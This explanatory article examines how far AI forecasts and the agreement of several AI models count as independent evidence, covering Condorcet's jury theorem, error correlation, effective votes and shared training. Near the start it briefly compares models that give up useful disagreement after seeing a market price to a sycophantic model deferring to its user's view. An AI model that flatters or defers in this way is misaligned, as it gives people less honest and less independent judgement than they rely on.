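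If an AI's forecast already takes the market price into account, a reader who treats it as separate evidence counts the price twice, even if the AI has added information. Suppose the market price implies a 70% probability, and the AI correctly combines this with news that traders missed to reach 75%. The reader should then adopt 75%, because averaging it with the price would give the price too much weight.

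Showing an AI the price can also reduce what it adds. Tiwari and colleagues had models answer the same questions with and without the existing forecast. The models were more accurate when they saw it, with their Brier score improving from 0.102 to 0.098. But the largest improvement their forecasts could make to the existing one fell by about half, from 0.0015 to 0.0007, and their average disagreement with it fell from 13 percentage points to 7. The models seem to have abandoned some useful disagreements along with their mistakes, much as a sycophantic model does when it learns its user's view.

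An AI that can search the web is difficult to shield from the market price. Alur and colleagues blocked the main prediction-market sites, but a news article that quotes the odds could still reveal the price. In tests on past events, a search can also turn up the outcome. Alur and colleagues estimated that about 1.65% of search results contained information from after the forecast date, although removing the suspect forecasts barely changed the system's score. They also tested the system on open markets. On the 64 that closed soon afterwards, it scored 0.100 without seeing the price, and the price scored 0.111, but the sample is too small to show which was better.

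The two forecasts should also use information up to the same date. A model that works only from its training data has no information about later events, while a market's closing price reflects news up to the close. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) therefore compares each model with the market price on the date its training data ended, as well as with the closing price.

A forecaster who wants the AI's most accurate answer should show it the market price, but one who wants to know whether the market has missed something should withhold it. A forecaster can do both by recording the AI's forecast before revealing the price, then asking for a second forecast. The first forecast can be tested against the market, but the second should not count as evidence beyond the price itself.

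## Do several AI models that agree count as several witnesses?

Someone who has no expert opinion to compare with an AI's can still ask several AIs. But even if nine models from seven companies all gave the same diagnosis, they could all be wrong, because models often make the same mistakes. In one test, nine models provided only about as much evidence as two independent judges.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

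The case for asking more people goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published his jury theorem in 1785. The theorem covers questions with two possible answers, one of which is right. It assumes that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong and that the votes are conditionally independent. The majority's accuracy then rises toward 100% as the group grows. If each voter is right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right 90% of the time and a majority of nine 98% of the time.

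*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) applies the theorem to people who consult several models. If the advisers are independent and equally accurate, the strength of the evidence depends only on the margin of the vote, so eight to six is as strong as two to zero. If each adviser is right 70% of the time, both results have a likelihood ratio of (0.7/0.3)² = 5.4, which raises a probability of 50% to 84%.

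Independent advisers should disagree fairly often. If twenty of them are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, but at least two will dissent 61% of the time. If the models in a large panel rarely disagree, either the questions are easy or the models are not independent.

Real panels usually fall well short of the theorem's predictions. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) had three models decide how prediction markets should be settled. Each model was right about 82% of the time. If the models had been independent, their majority would have been right about 91% of the time, but it was right 83% of the time.

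### How many votes is a panel worth?

We can use the correlation between its members' errors to estimate how much a panel loses. Each model scores 1 on a question it gets wrong and 0 on a question it gets right, and r is the average correlation between two models' scores. This measure is zero if the votes are conditionally independent and each model is equally accurate whichever answer is right, whereas Spiro's forecast errors were correlated even for independent forecasters.

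If one model's score has variance v, the average score of k models has variance v × (1 + (k − 1)r)/k. The average score of n independent models has variance v/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes, which is the number of independent voters that would carry as much information as the panel:

effective number of votes = k/(1 + (k − 1)r)

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces this idea to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling. As the panel grows, the effective number of votes approaches a ceiling of 1/r.

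In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.391 among nine models. The panel was therefore worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes, and adding more models with the same correlation could never raise this above about 2.6.

| Models on the panel | Effective votes if r = 0.1 | if r = 0.391 | if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
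| 5 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| no limit | 10 | 2.6 | 1.25 |

Dependence also limits how accurate a majority can become. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) had 28 models approve or reject factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to trick questions. Eight were commercial models from 2026 or shortly before, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, with extended reasoning switched off. The other twenty were smaller, mostly older models with downloadable weights. Li and Hai assume that each vote depends on a hidden score that is partly shared with the other models. Between downloadable models from different families, these scores correlated at about 0.59. This measure gives higher values than r does for the same votes. If every model were right 80%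 of the time and every pair had this correlation, their formula implies that adding models could lower the majority's error rate only to about 14%, from 20% for a single model.

The effective number of votes is only a rough guide, because it depends on pairs of models, while a unanimous verdict depends on all of them. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often every model fails at once. Suppose two panels have three models each, and every model gets half of a set of two-answer questions wrong. On the first panel, all three models are right about a quarter of the questions, and a different pair is wrong about each of the other quarters. On the second, all three are wrong about a quarter of the questions, and a different model is wrong alone about each of the other quarters. Any two models' errors have a correlation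 of zero on both panels, so the formula gives each panel three effective votes. But unanimous verdicts are always right on the first panel and always wrong on the second.

Chen compared 67 models from 21 providers, ranging from small open models to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 330 competition mathematics problems, all 67 models failed the same 17, or 5.2%, compared with the roughly 2% expected from their pairwise correlations. Some of these failures may be due to errors in the answer key or the automatic grading. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) found that on the full set of 500 problems, twelve attempts by a single model included a right answer 98.6% of the time.

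### Nine judges from seven developers

Kohli's judges were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3, all released in 2024 or 2025. In the main test, they classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. For example, if a man is playing a guitar on a stage, does it follow that he has an audience? A hundred people had answered each question, and Kohli took their most common answer as the right one.

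Individual judges were wrong on 28% to 36% of these questions. If nine independent judges were each right 68% of the time, all nine would be right on only 3% of questions. In fact, all nine were right on 29%. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, when we would expect fewer than one if the judges were independent.

Kohli repeated the test on similar questions from another source (SNLI), on questions about which of two explanations fits a story better (AlphaNLI), and on pairs of chatbot replies in which one reply is better (RewardBench). The last column below shows how often the majority would have been right if the judges had been independent. For the first three tests, the simulation allows for some questions being harder than others.

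| Test | Effective votes | Panel's majority right | Best single judge right | Majority if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (main test) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel did no better than its best member, but Kohli could identify that member only by marking every judge's answers. On the main test, a judge picked at random would have been right about 67.5% of the time, so the panel's 72% was an improvement for anyone who didn't know which judge to trust.

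Unanimity was much weaker evidence than the theorem suggests. All nine judges agreed on 319 questions and were right on 90.9% of them, whereas independent judges would have been right on 99.99%. Two independent judges who were each right 68% of the time would be right about 90% of the time when they agreed, if their mistakes were spread evenly over the two wrong answers. Agreement among all nine was therefore about as strong as agreement between two independent judges, which fits the estimate of 2.18 votes. Unanimity was still useful, because the panel was right only 63.1% of the time when at least one judge disagreed.

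Choosing models from different companies did little to reduce the correlation between judges. It averaged about 0.44 for judges from the same company and 0.39 for judges from different ones. The three most closely correlated pairs were all from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each company, the effective number of votes fell to 1.93. Changing the wording of the prompt or the randomness of the answers made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

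However, an "error" in these sentence tests is an answer that differs from the most common one among 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagree. Of the 51 questions that every judge got "wrong", 36 came from the third on which people disagreed most. On average, 35% of people gave the same answer as the panel. Some of the judges' shared errors may therefore be reasonable readings that most people did not choose.

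This probably doesn't explain the whole result. On the 179 questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. On RewardBench, where the right answers don't come from a vote of 100 people, the panel was worth even less.

### Are people more independent than models?

Kohli simulated panels of people by drawing ten answers to each question from the pooled answers of the 100 people, as if the people were interchangeable. Kohli reports that these panels had 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as the models. By the same method, a panel of nine, the same size as the models' panel, would have had about 3.9 to 5.5.

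More seriously, the method marks people against their own most common answer. If most people misread a sentence in the same way, their misreading counts as the right answer, and the minority who read it correctly count as wrong. The human figure therefore leaves out the most widely shared human errors, while an error shared by all nine models counts in full. A fair comparison would need a right answer that doesn't depend on what people think.

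*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) gives a figure for human experts on a very different task. Fifteen people with experience of running web-page tests looked at two versions of a page and predicted which had performed better with real customers. They agreed quite strongly but did no better than chance, and Dooskin estimates that they were equivalent to about 1.8 independent experts. This estimate is based on how similar their votes were, not their errors, so it is not directly comparable with Kohli's. But it shows that human experts can be as dependent on one another as AI models are.

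### How often do models give the same wrong answer?

Kohli's correlation measures how often models are wrong together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often models that are wrong together choose the same wrong answer.

The study used two public collections of multiple-choice results, with models from 2024 or earlier. On Helm, which covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time on average. If they had picked among the three wrong options at random, they would have matched a third of the time. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

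Suppose one model answers a four-option question, and a second model is right 80% of the time whether or not the first is. If the second model chose its wrong answers at random, it would repeat 6.7% of the first model's mistakes (0.2 × 1/3), so agreement would be 12 times as likely when the first model was right as when it was wrong. If the second model chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong, it would repeat 12% of the first model's mistakes, and this likelihood ratio would fall to 6.7. The ratio would fall further if the two models also tended to be wrong about the same questions.

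Kim and colleagues then looked at which features predict that two models will agree on wrong answers. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, models from the same company gave the same wrong answer 7 percentage points more often, and models with the same basic architecture 8 points more often, with other features held constant. Models of similar size also agreed more. On Helm, sharing a company added only 2 points, while accuracy mattered much more. Two models of average accuracy gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and two that were both one standard deviation above average did so about 74% of the time. Researchers dispute whether this trend shows that models are becoming more alike or only that the questions more accurate models still get wrong are harder.

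Some pairs gave almost identical answers. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting them. A user who consulted both would have counted one opinion twice, and could not have known this from the companies' names.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 60 résumés for 30 jobs. They counted the difference between a model's rating and a human's as the model's error, and different models' errors correlated at about 0.65 on average. In a simulation where 20 employers each interviewed the top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interviews even when every employer used a different model. If the employers had chosen at random, 0.3% would have got none. Some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuitable, but the 20 rejections each received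 should not count as 20 separate judgements of their ability.

### Does a vote beat the best model?

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions on Colombian law. The models ranged from WizardLM-2 and Command R, released in 2024, to GPT-5.4, GLM 5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate, at 0.905. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, even though at least one model gave the right answer for each of 98.4% of the questions.

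The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Questions that only one or two models missed could inflate this average. Shared errors can also come from the questions themselves. Two of the ten hardest were about a document the models hadn't seen, and another had a misprint in one of its options.

Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help, which is true for someone who already knows which model is best. But the vote beat 11 of the 15 models individually, and it beat their average score of about 0.75 by almost ten points. It gave Command R, which scored 0.577, the same weight as Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a vote among the four strongest models might have done better.

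Even when a vote can't improve on the best model's answers, the other models' verdicts can show which of those answers to trust. Suppose a lawyer relies on the best model and asks four others as a check. Whenever they disagree with it, the lawyer could look up the statute instead of adopting their answer. The usefulness of this check depends on how often the other models disagree when the best model is wrong.

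Agreement between models is stronger evidence when there are many possible wrong answers. Liu had Qwen3-235B attempt 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition twelve times each, then compared ways of choosing among its answers. The model's most common answer was right for 11 problems, while the answer favoured by a panel of four models was right for 17. The panel consisted of Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5, all from 2025 or early 2026. The answers were whole numbers from 0 to 999, and the four models never all agreed on a wrong one.

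On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, Liu's panel raised accuracy only from 43.8% to 46.2%, and all four models chose the same wrong option on 14.3% of the questions. These scores are suspiciously low, since Chen measured 85% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone on a sample from the same test, so some of the shared errors may come from how Liu collected or marked the answers. Even so, multiple-choice questions probably produce more false agreement, because there are fewer wrong answers to choose from.

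Choosing a diverse panel can help a little. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared diverse panels with other panels of similar ability. The diverse panels gave fewer wrong answers on all ten tests. The reduction was largest on Humanity's Last Exam, where they gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions but also left 5.5 more unanswered. On MMLU-Pro the reduction was less than one per 100.

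Li and Hai show that a unanimous verdict can even be weaker evidence than a nearly unanimous one. Suppose nine models each approve 75% of good proposals and 25% of bad ones, and their votes are much more closely correlated on bad proposals than on good ones. If a bad proposal has a flaw that all the models overlook, all nine will approve it. A good proposal more often gets one or two votes against. A vote of eight to one can then be stronger evidence that the proposal is good than a vote of nine to nil.

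### Judges that agree with each other more than with the outcome

Dooskin's study comes from Squoosh, a company that sells AI predictions of how web pages will perform. The study used records of A/B tests, in which a business shows two versions of a page to different visitors and counts how many buy something or sign up. Two Google models, Gemini 3 Flash (released in late 2025) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (early 2026), each voted at least 16 times on which version had won.

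Dooskin measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The two models' verdicts on 159 tests agreed at 0.74, and Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts under two different prompts agreed at 0.88. Each judge's verdicts agreed much less with the actual outcomes, at only about 0.2.

Unreliable outcomes do not seem to explain the difference. About 44% of the recorded wins were too small to be statistically significant, so even an excellent judge would have missed many of them. But when Dooskin looked only at the significant results, Gemini 3 Flash agreed with them even less, at about 0.11. Dooskin suggests that the models learned the same folk wisdom about web design that the people who compiled the records believed. If so, a common source explains why the judges agreed with each other and why they agreed with the less reliable records.

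Dooskin estimated that 16 votes from one model were worth about two independent votes. Strong agreement within a panel appeared to identify some better predictions. When at least 80% of the votes favoured one version, kappa on the significant results rose to 0.31 (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.56). A later test of unanimous verdicts on 33 other pages found no such benefit, with a kappa of −0.10, but it was too small to settle the matter. The unanimous verdicts in that test matched those from an earlier run in all 31 cases that could be compared, so the panel was very consistent without being reliably right.

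*Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) reports a similar pattern among three models that classified students' difficulties in 100 excerpts from mathematics tutoring. The models agreed with each other at 0.76 to 0.78 and with the human consensus at 0.52 to 0.60. This is weaker evidence of shared error than the web-page study, because no outcome showed whether the models or the humans were right. The two human raters had agreed with each other at only about 0.59 before they discussed their answers.

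### Asking one model many times

A user can also ask one model the same question repeatedly and see how often it gives the same answer. Developers call this self-consistency, and taking the most common answer often improves accuracy because it removes occasional mistakes. But the samples differ only in the random choice of tokens, so more samples show what the model usually answers, whether or not that answer is right.

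Suppose a model answers questions that each have two possible answers. On seven questions in ten, it is right 80% of the time, and on the other three it is right only 20% of the time. One sample is right 62% of the time. The most common answer among 50 samples is right about 70% of the time, and the most common among a million would be no more accurate. About 80% of the samples agree on every question, so the level of agreement doesn't help the user find the three in ten where the model is usually wrong. The jury theorem doesn't apply to those three, because each sample is more likely to be wrong than right.

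In Li and Hai's tests, the hidden scores behind two samples from the same model had a median correlation of 1.00. Taking the majority verdict of three samples barely helped. The models gave one-word verdicts without extended reasoning. Samples might differ more if a model worked through each problem differently each time.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, examined 265,000 answers from GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano, all released in April 2025. The 53 participants in a graduate course had collected the answers, sampling 50 for each question they tried. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test with four options per question, and AIME, a mathematics competition.

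Agreement among the samples weakly predicted whether the most common answer was right. The rank correlation was 0.20 to 0.38 on the science questions and 0.31 to 0.59 on the mathematics problems, where a model that is guessing is unlikely to give the same number repeatedly. GPT-4.1 had the lowest correlation on the science questions, although its samples agreed most.

| Model on the science questions | Average agreement among samples | Most common answer right | Right when at least 80% agreed |
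|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 52% | 64% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 79% | 58% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 48% | 52% |

At least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases. The answer they agreed on was right 52% of the time, compared with 48% overall, so a user would have learned very little from seeing this level of agreement. Agreement was more useful with GPT-4.1 mini, especially when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.

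Many of these mistakes recurred when different people wrote the prompts. For 28% of the science questions, GPT-4.1 was consistently wrong for every participant who tried them. Ding notes that a few of the questions may be ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked as correct, which would make the model look worse than it was.

Part of the agreement came from the order of the options. Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions and checked whether the models still chose the same content. GPT-4.1's most common answer stayed the same in every order for only 56% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's for 35%. Both models chose option D too rarely, whatever it contained. Changing the order between attempts therefore helps a user who repeats a multiple-choice question, because a model can give the same answer each time due to the option's position, which can look like confidence in the answer.

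Ding also sampled three newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, ten times each on 48 of the science questions. When at least 80% of the samples agreed, Sonnet was wrong 20% of the time and Opus 36%. This is too little data to rank the models reliably, but it suggests that the problem is not confined to one company or to models from early 2025. Of the 14 questions that both Sonnet and GPT-4.1 got wrong, they chose the same wrong option on ten. Their general preferences among the wrong options would have produced about five matches.

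Ding calculated that stopping repeated sampling once the answers had settled would have used 60% fewer samples with no loss of accuracy. If the first several answers agree, there is little point in asking the same model again, and a user who wants more evidence would do better to look elsewhere.

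## Do models agree because of shared training, hard questions or the truth?

Rival models often make the same mistakes, perhaps because they learned them from the same data or because some questions are harder than others. Much of their agreement may be harmless, since models that describe the same world accurately should give the same answers. Researchers have had only limited success in separating these causes, but someone who just wants to know how far to trust the models often doesn't need to separate them.

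### When some questions are harder than others

Suppose half of a set of yes-or-no questions are easy and half are hard, and a model gets 5% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones wrong. A second model has the same error rates but shares no training data with the first, and on any given question their mistakes are unrelated. Each model is right 75% of the time overall. When the two agree, they are right 85% of the time. They would be right 90% of the time if every question were equally hard and each model's overall accuracy were still 75%.

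| Questions | Both models right | Both models wrong | Right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| easy half | 90.25% | 0.25% | 99.7% |
| hard half | 30.25% | 20.25% | 60% |
| whole set | 60.25% | 10.25% | 85% |
| if all were equally hard | 56.25% | 6.25% | 90% |

The difference arises because both models make most of their mistakes on the hard half. If e is the error rate on a question, both models get that question wrong with probability e². Averaged over all the questions, this is

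average of e² = (average of e)² + variance of e

which is 0.0625 + 0.04 = 0.1025 here. The more the questions vary in difficulty, the more often the models fail together.

Copying could produce the same results. Suppose all the questions were equally hard, and the second model copied the first on 21% of them and otherwise judged for itself with 75% accuracy. Both models would again be right on 60.25% of questions and both wrong on 10.25%, so nobody could tell from their marks which explanation was correct. A user who can't tell easy questions from hard ones should be 85% confident in an answer the models agree on, whichever explanation is correct.

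The cause of shared mistakes matters to a user who can recognize hard questions. If the mistakes come from difficulty, that user can be almost certain of an agreed answer to an easy question but only 60% confident of an agreed answer to a hard one. If they come from copying, the user can be 85% confident of any agreed answer.

The cause of the agreement also affects whether asking more models helps. In the example, each model answers 55% of the hard questions correctly, so adding models makes the majority more accurate, but it would take about 270 independent models to reach 95% accuracy on those questions. If most models were wrong about the hard questions, perhaps because of a popular misconception, adding models would make the majority wrong more often.

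Software engineers met this problem decades ago. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a vote among the programs decides the output. This removes most failures if the programs fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 that engineers cannot assume this independence, because all the teams work from one specification and may misread the same parts of it (recounted in Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). Knight and Leveson tested the assumption a year later. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities each wrote a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, without communicating with each other. On a million test inputs, the programs failed together significantly more often than independent programs would have. A few kinds of mistake, mostly in geometry, caused most of the shared failures.

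Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Forty-eight of the programs passed a first check. At least two of these failed on the same input in 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Most of these failures came from one error. The program had to decide whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size, and many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. The error appeared in all three languages and in agents from several companies.

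Shared training could explain this if the models had all learned the same shortcut from published code. But the programmers of 1986 also made mistakes in geometry, and they had no web text to learn from. So the task itself is probably part of the cause, although the programmers may have shared textbooks.

Voting still helped the AI programs. A majority of three failed on 131 inputs on average, compared with 387 for a single program. But one very faulty program accounts for more than half of the 387, and voting could not correct the geometric error when two of the three programs shared it.

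### Do stronger models make more similar mistakes?

To compare models of different accuracy, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure of similarity that allows for how often the models are right:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two models would agree if their mistakes were unrelated and spread evenly over the wrong options. If two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, their expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2/3 = 65.3%. If they agree on 80% of questions, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. A score of 0 means they agree as often as independent models would, and 1 means they always agree. The full measure uses the probability that each model gives to each option, not just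 its final answer.

Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models, all released by early 2025, on two collections of hard multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group that came from different developers. Similarity was higher in the more accurate groups on both collections, and it rose with accuracy in all 14 subjects of one of them. Stronger models seem to make more similar mistakes, as Kim and colleagues also found.

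Similarity can rise in this way even if models have no more mistakes in common than before. Suppose 50 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions mislead every model. Two weak models each miss these 50 and 350 others, and their mistakes on the remaining 950 questions are unrelated. Two strong models each miss the same 50 but only 50 others.

| | Two weak models | Two strong models |
|---|---|---|
| Each model right | 60% | 90% |
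| Questions both get wrong | 179 | 53 |
| Similarity | 0.08 | 0.47 |
| Right when they agree | 68% | 94% |

The strong models are wrong together less often than the weak models, but nearly all of their shared mistakes are on the misleading questions. Their similarity is much higher because they make far fewer other mistakes. A user should trust agreement between the strong models more than agreement between the weak ones, but less than the 99% their accuracy would justify if they were independent. A rising similarity score is therefore a reason to discount agreement between strong models, but it doesn't show that their agreement is becoming less reliable.

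Goel and colleagues checked whether difficulty could explain their results. They sorted questions by how many models got them right and found that the models were about equally similar at every level, and slightly more similar on the hardest questions. They concluded that difficulty was not an important cause of the trend, but later research on how much agreement to expect has cast doubt on this conclusion.

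### How much agreement should we expect?

An analyst can say that models agree too much only by comparing their agreement with a baseline, the amount expected if the models were independent. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that the choice of baseline can determine whether the analyst finds too much agreement.

They reanalysed the two collections of test results that Kim and colleagues had used, which cover 72 and 451 models in their version. Their method, item response theory, comes from the design of examinations for people. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each test item, then uses them to predict how likely the model is to get the item right:

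P(model j is right on item i) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is higher for easier items, aᵢ measures how well the item separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ converts the result into a probability. The researchers subtracted these predictions from the actual results and checked whether the differences were correlated across models.

When the analysis treated every item as equally difficult, most pairs of models had strongly correlated results, as in the earlier studies. When it let difficulty vary, the correlations shrank substantially, and some changed from strongly positive to slightly negative. On this evidence, models agree mainly because the same questions are easy or hard for them.

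This conflicts with what Goel and colleagues found, perhaps because the two groups define difficulty differently. Goel and colleagues sorted questions only by how many models answered them correctly. Jo and colleagues gave each answer option its own difficulty, so a wrong option that most models choose counts as a hard item. Their baseline can therefore explain why models choose the same wrong answer as well as why they miss the same question. But models may choose the same wrong option because they all learned the same misconception, in which case the baseline would count an effect of shared training as difficulty.

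The researchers demonstrated a version of this problem. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably share much of their training, the correlations almost disappeared. If all the models in a set miss a question for the same reason, the results look the same as if the question were just hard. The correlations among OpenAI's models reappeared as the researchers added models from other companies, some of which got those questions right.

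The same pattern appeared among 57 simpler programs that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Forty of them used one method, random forests. These forty looked independent when analysed alone, but their similarity became visible once the analysis included programs that used other methods. Excessive agreement is therefore hardest to detect when all the available models are alike.

Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain any pattern of agreement. For two models, an analyst could sort the questions into four types by whether both models are right, only the first is, only the second is, or neither is. Within each type, both results are certain, so learning one adds no information about the other. The models would count as independent even if one had copied every answer from the other. The same method works for any number of models, though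 more models require more types. In the real data, correlations moved towards zero as the researchers allowed models to have more kinds of ability.

Some baselines are still better than others. Jo and colleagues recommend choosing them based on a theory of how models answer questions, trying several, and investigating when they disagree. They followed this advice by giving each model two kinds of ability instead of one. In the larger collection, the models then formed two clusters that matched their origins, such as who had contributed them and which family they belonged to, but not their overall accuracy or their strengths in different subjects. This is good evidence that common origins make some models agree more than difficulty alone would explain. In the smaller collection, the abilities fell roughly along a single line, and the researchers could not tell whether the models were independent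 or just too similar to reveal their dependence.

A poor baseline can also make chance agreement look like a shared weakness. *ADAGE* (2026), a test of reasoning about proverbs in several languages, measures what share of the wrong answers to a question go to the most popular wrong option. With three wrong options, it uses a third as the baseline, since that is the share each would get if the answers were spread evenly. The measured share was more than half even in Amharic, where the models did little better than guessing, and *ADAGE* attributes this to shared weaknesses. But if five models each chose a wrong option at random, the most popular one would get 56% of their answers on average. The correct baseline depends on how many models got the question wrong.

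A test's format can explain a pattern in its results. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that each of 24 models tended to get right or wrong together, as one would expect if the questions required the same knowledge. Apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters. The pattern followed the letters when Ali reordered the options, and it depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. When Ali gave a model credit only for questions it got right in every order, little of the pattern remained.

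A researcher who wants to know whether training has made models too similar has good reason to adjust for how hard the questions are. A user who can't judge difficulty can't make that adjustment, so agreement caused by hard questions is still weaker evidence for them than agreement between independent models. In the first example, an analyst who adjusted for difficulty would find no excess agreement, but the user should still be 85% confident, not 90%. The effective number of votes is useful to such a user because it doesn't remove the effect of difficulty.

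### What does shared training contribute?

Models can learn the same mistakes from overlapping web pages, from each other's outputs or from people who rate answers in similar ways. Even models trained on different pages may share mistakes, because those pages are likely to contain the same popular misconceptions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that later training removes some errors that models pick up from text, including certain common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

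The clearest evidence that overlapping data makes models more alike comes from experiments that controlled the overlap. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of small models on datasets that shared from none to all of their examples. They compared the models' representations, the lists of numbers that a model computes for each input. The more examples two models shared, the more similar their representations generally were, for both image models and small language models.

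Training models on similar tasks can also make them more alike. Li and colleagues trained pairs of models on identical pictures of coloured shapes and digits but gave them different labels to learn, such as the shape for one model and the digit for the other. The more the labels overlapped, the more similar the models' representations became. Rival chatbots have similar tasks as well as similar data, so either could make them alike. The experiment didn't test whether the models made the same mistakes, and its models were far smaller than commercial ones.

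Evidence about commercial models is less direct. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, Fukui (2026) asked models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek ten yes-or-no questions about each of 300 writing systems. All four were wrong on 172 of the 3,000 questions, and they tended to do unusually badly on the same kinds of question. Fukui attributes this to their shared training text, which is plausible, but the study did not vary that text. Some of the questions may also have been unclear. About 44% of the shared errors were about whether a script was "used for religion", and a model could reasonably answer yes for any script in which people have written religious texts.

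The effect of distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, is harder to isolate. Models built directly from other models remain similar internally. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) compared how strongly different models weighted each token in 850 documents. Average agreement was 0.97 between a model and its instruction-tuned version (trained further to follow requests), 0.89 between models of different sizes from one family, and 0.76 between models from different laboratories with different data and tokenizers (the programs that divide text into tokens). Much of this similarity therefore does not require a common ancestor. These figures do not show how many mistakes distillation transfers, because it passes on answers rather than internal numbers. Researchers could measure this by training otherwise identical models with and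 without another model's outputs and comparing their errors.

Text written by one model can mislead others. *Before Words, Beyond Speech* (2026), a test about young children's nonverbal social behaviour, included questions with one wrong option written by an expert and two written by the model Qwen3-VL-32B. Across 17 models, each Qwen-written option drew an average of 39% of the wrong answers, and the expert's option drew 22%. Models from other families chose the Qwen-written options almost as often as Qwen models did. This could mean that models find the same falsehoods plausible, but the Qwen-written options may have been more convincing in general, in which case they would have fooled people too. The test also did not train models on these options. Still, the result suggests that tests with model-written wrong answers could overstate how often models would agree on a mistake elsewhere.

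Models may also agree because their developers used similar rating practices and instruction data. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose more steeply with accuracy among instruction-tuned models than among models without this training. For example, the original versions of Falcon3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which come from different developers, had a similarity of 0.04, while their instruction-tuned versions had a similarity of 0.17. Goel and colleagues suggest that developers may have used similar instruction data. The comparison is useful because each tuned model started from the corresponding original, but tuning may also have made the models more confident, which can raise this measure. Two identical models would have a similarity of 0 if they gave each answer to every yes-or-no question a probability of 50%.

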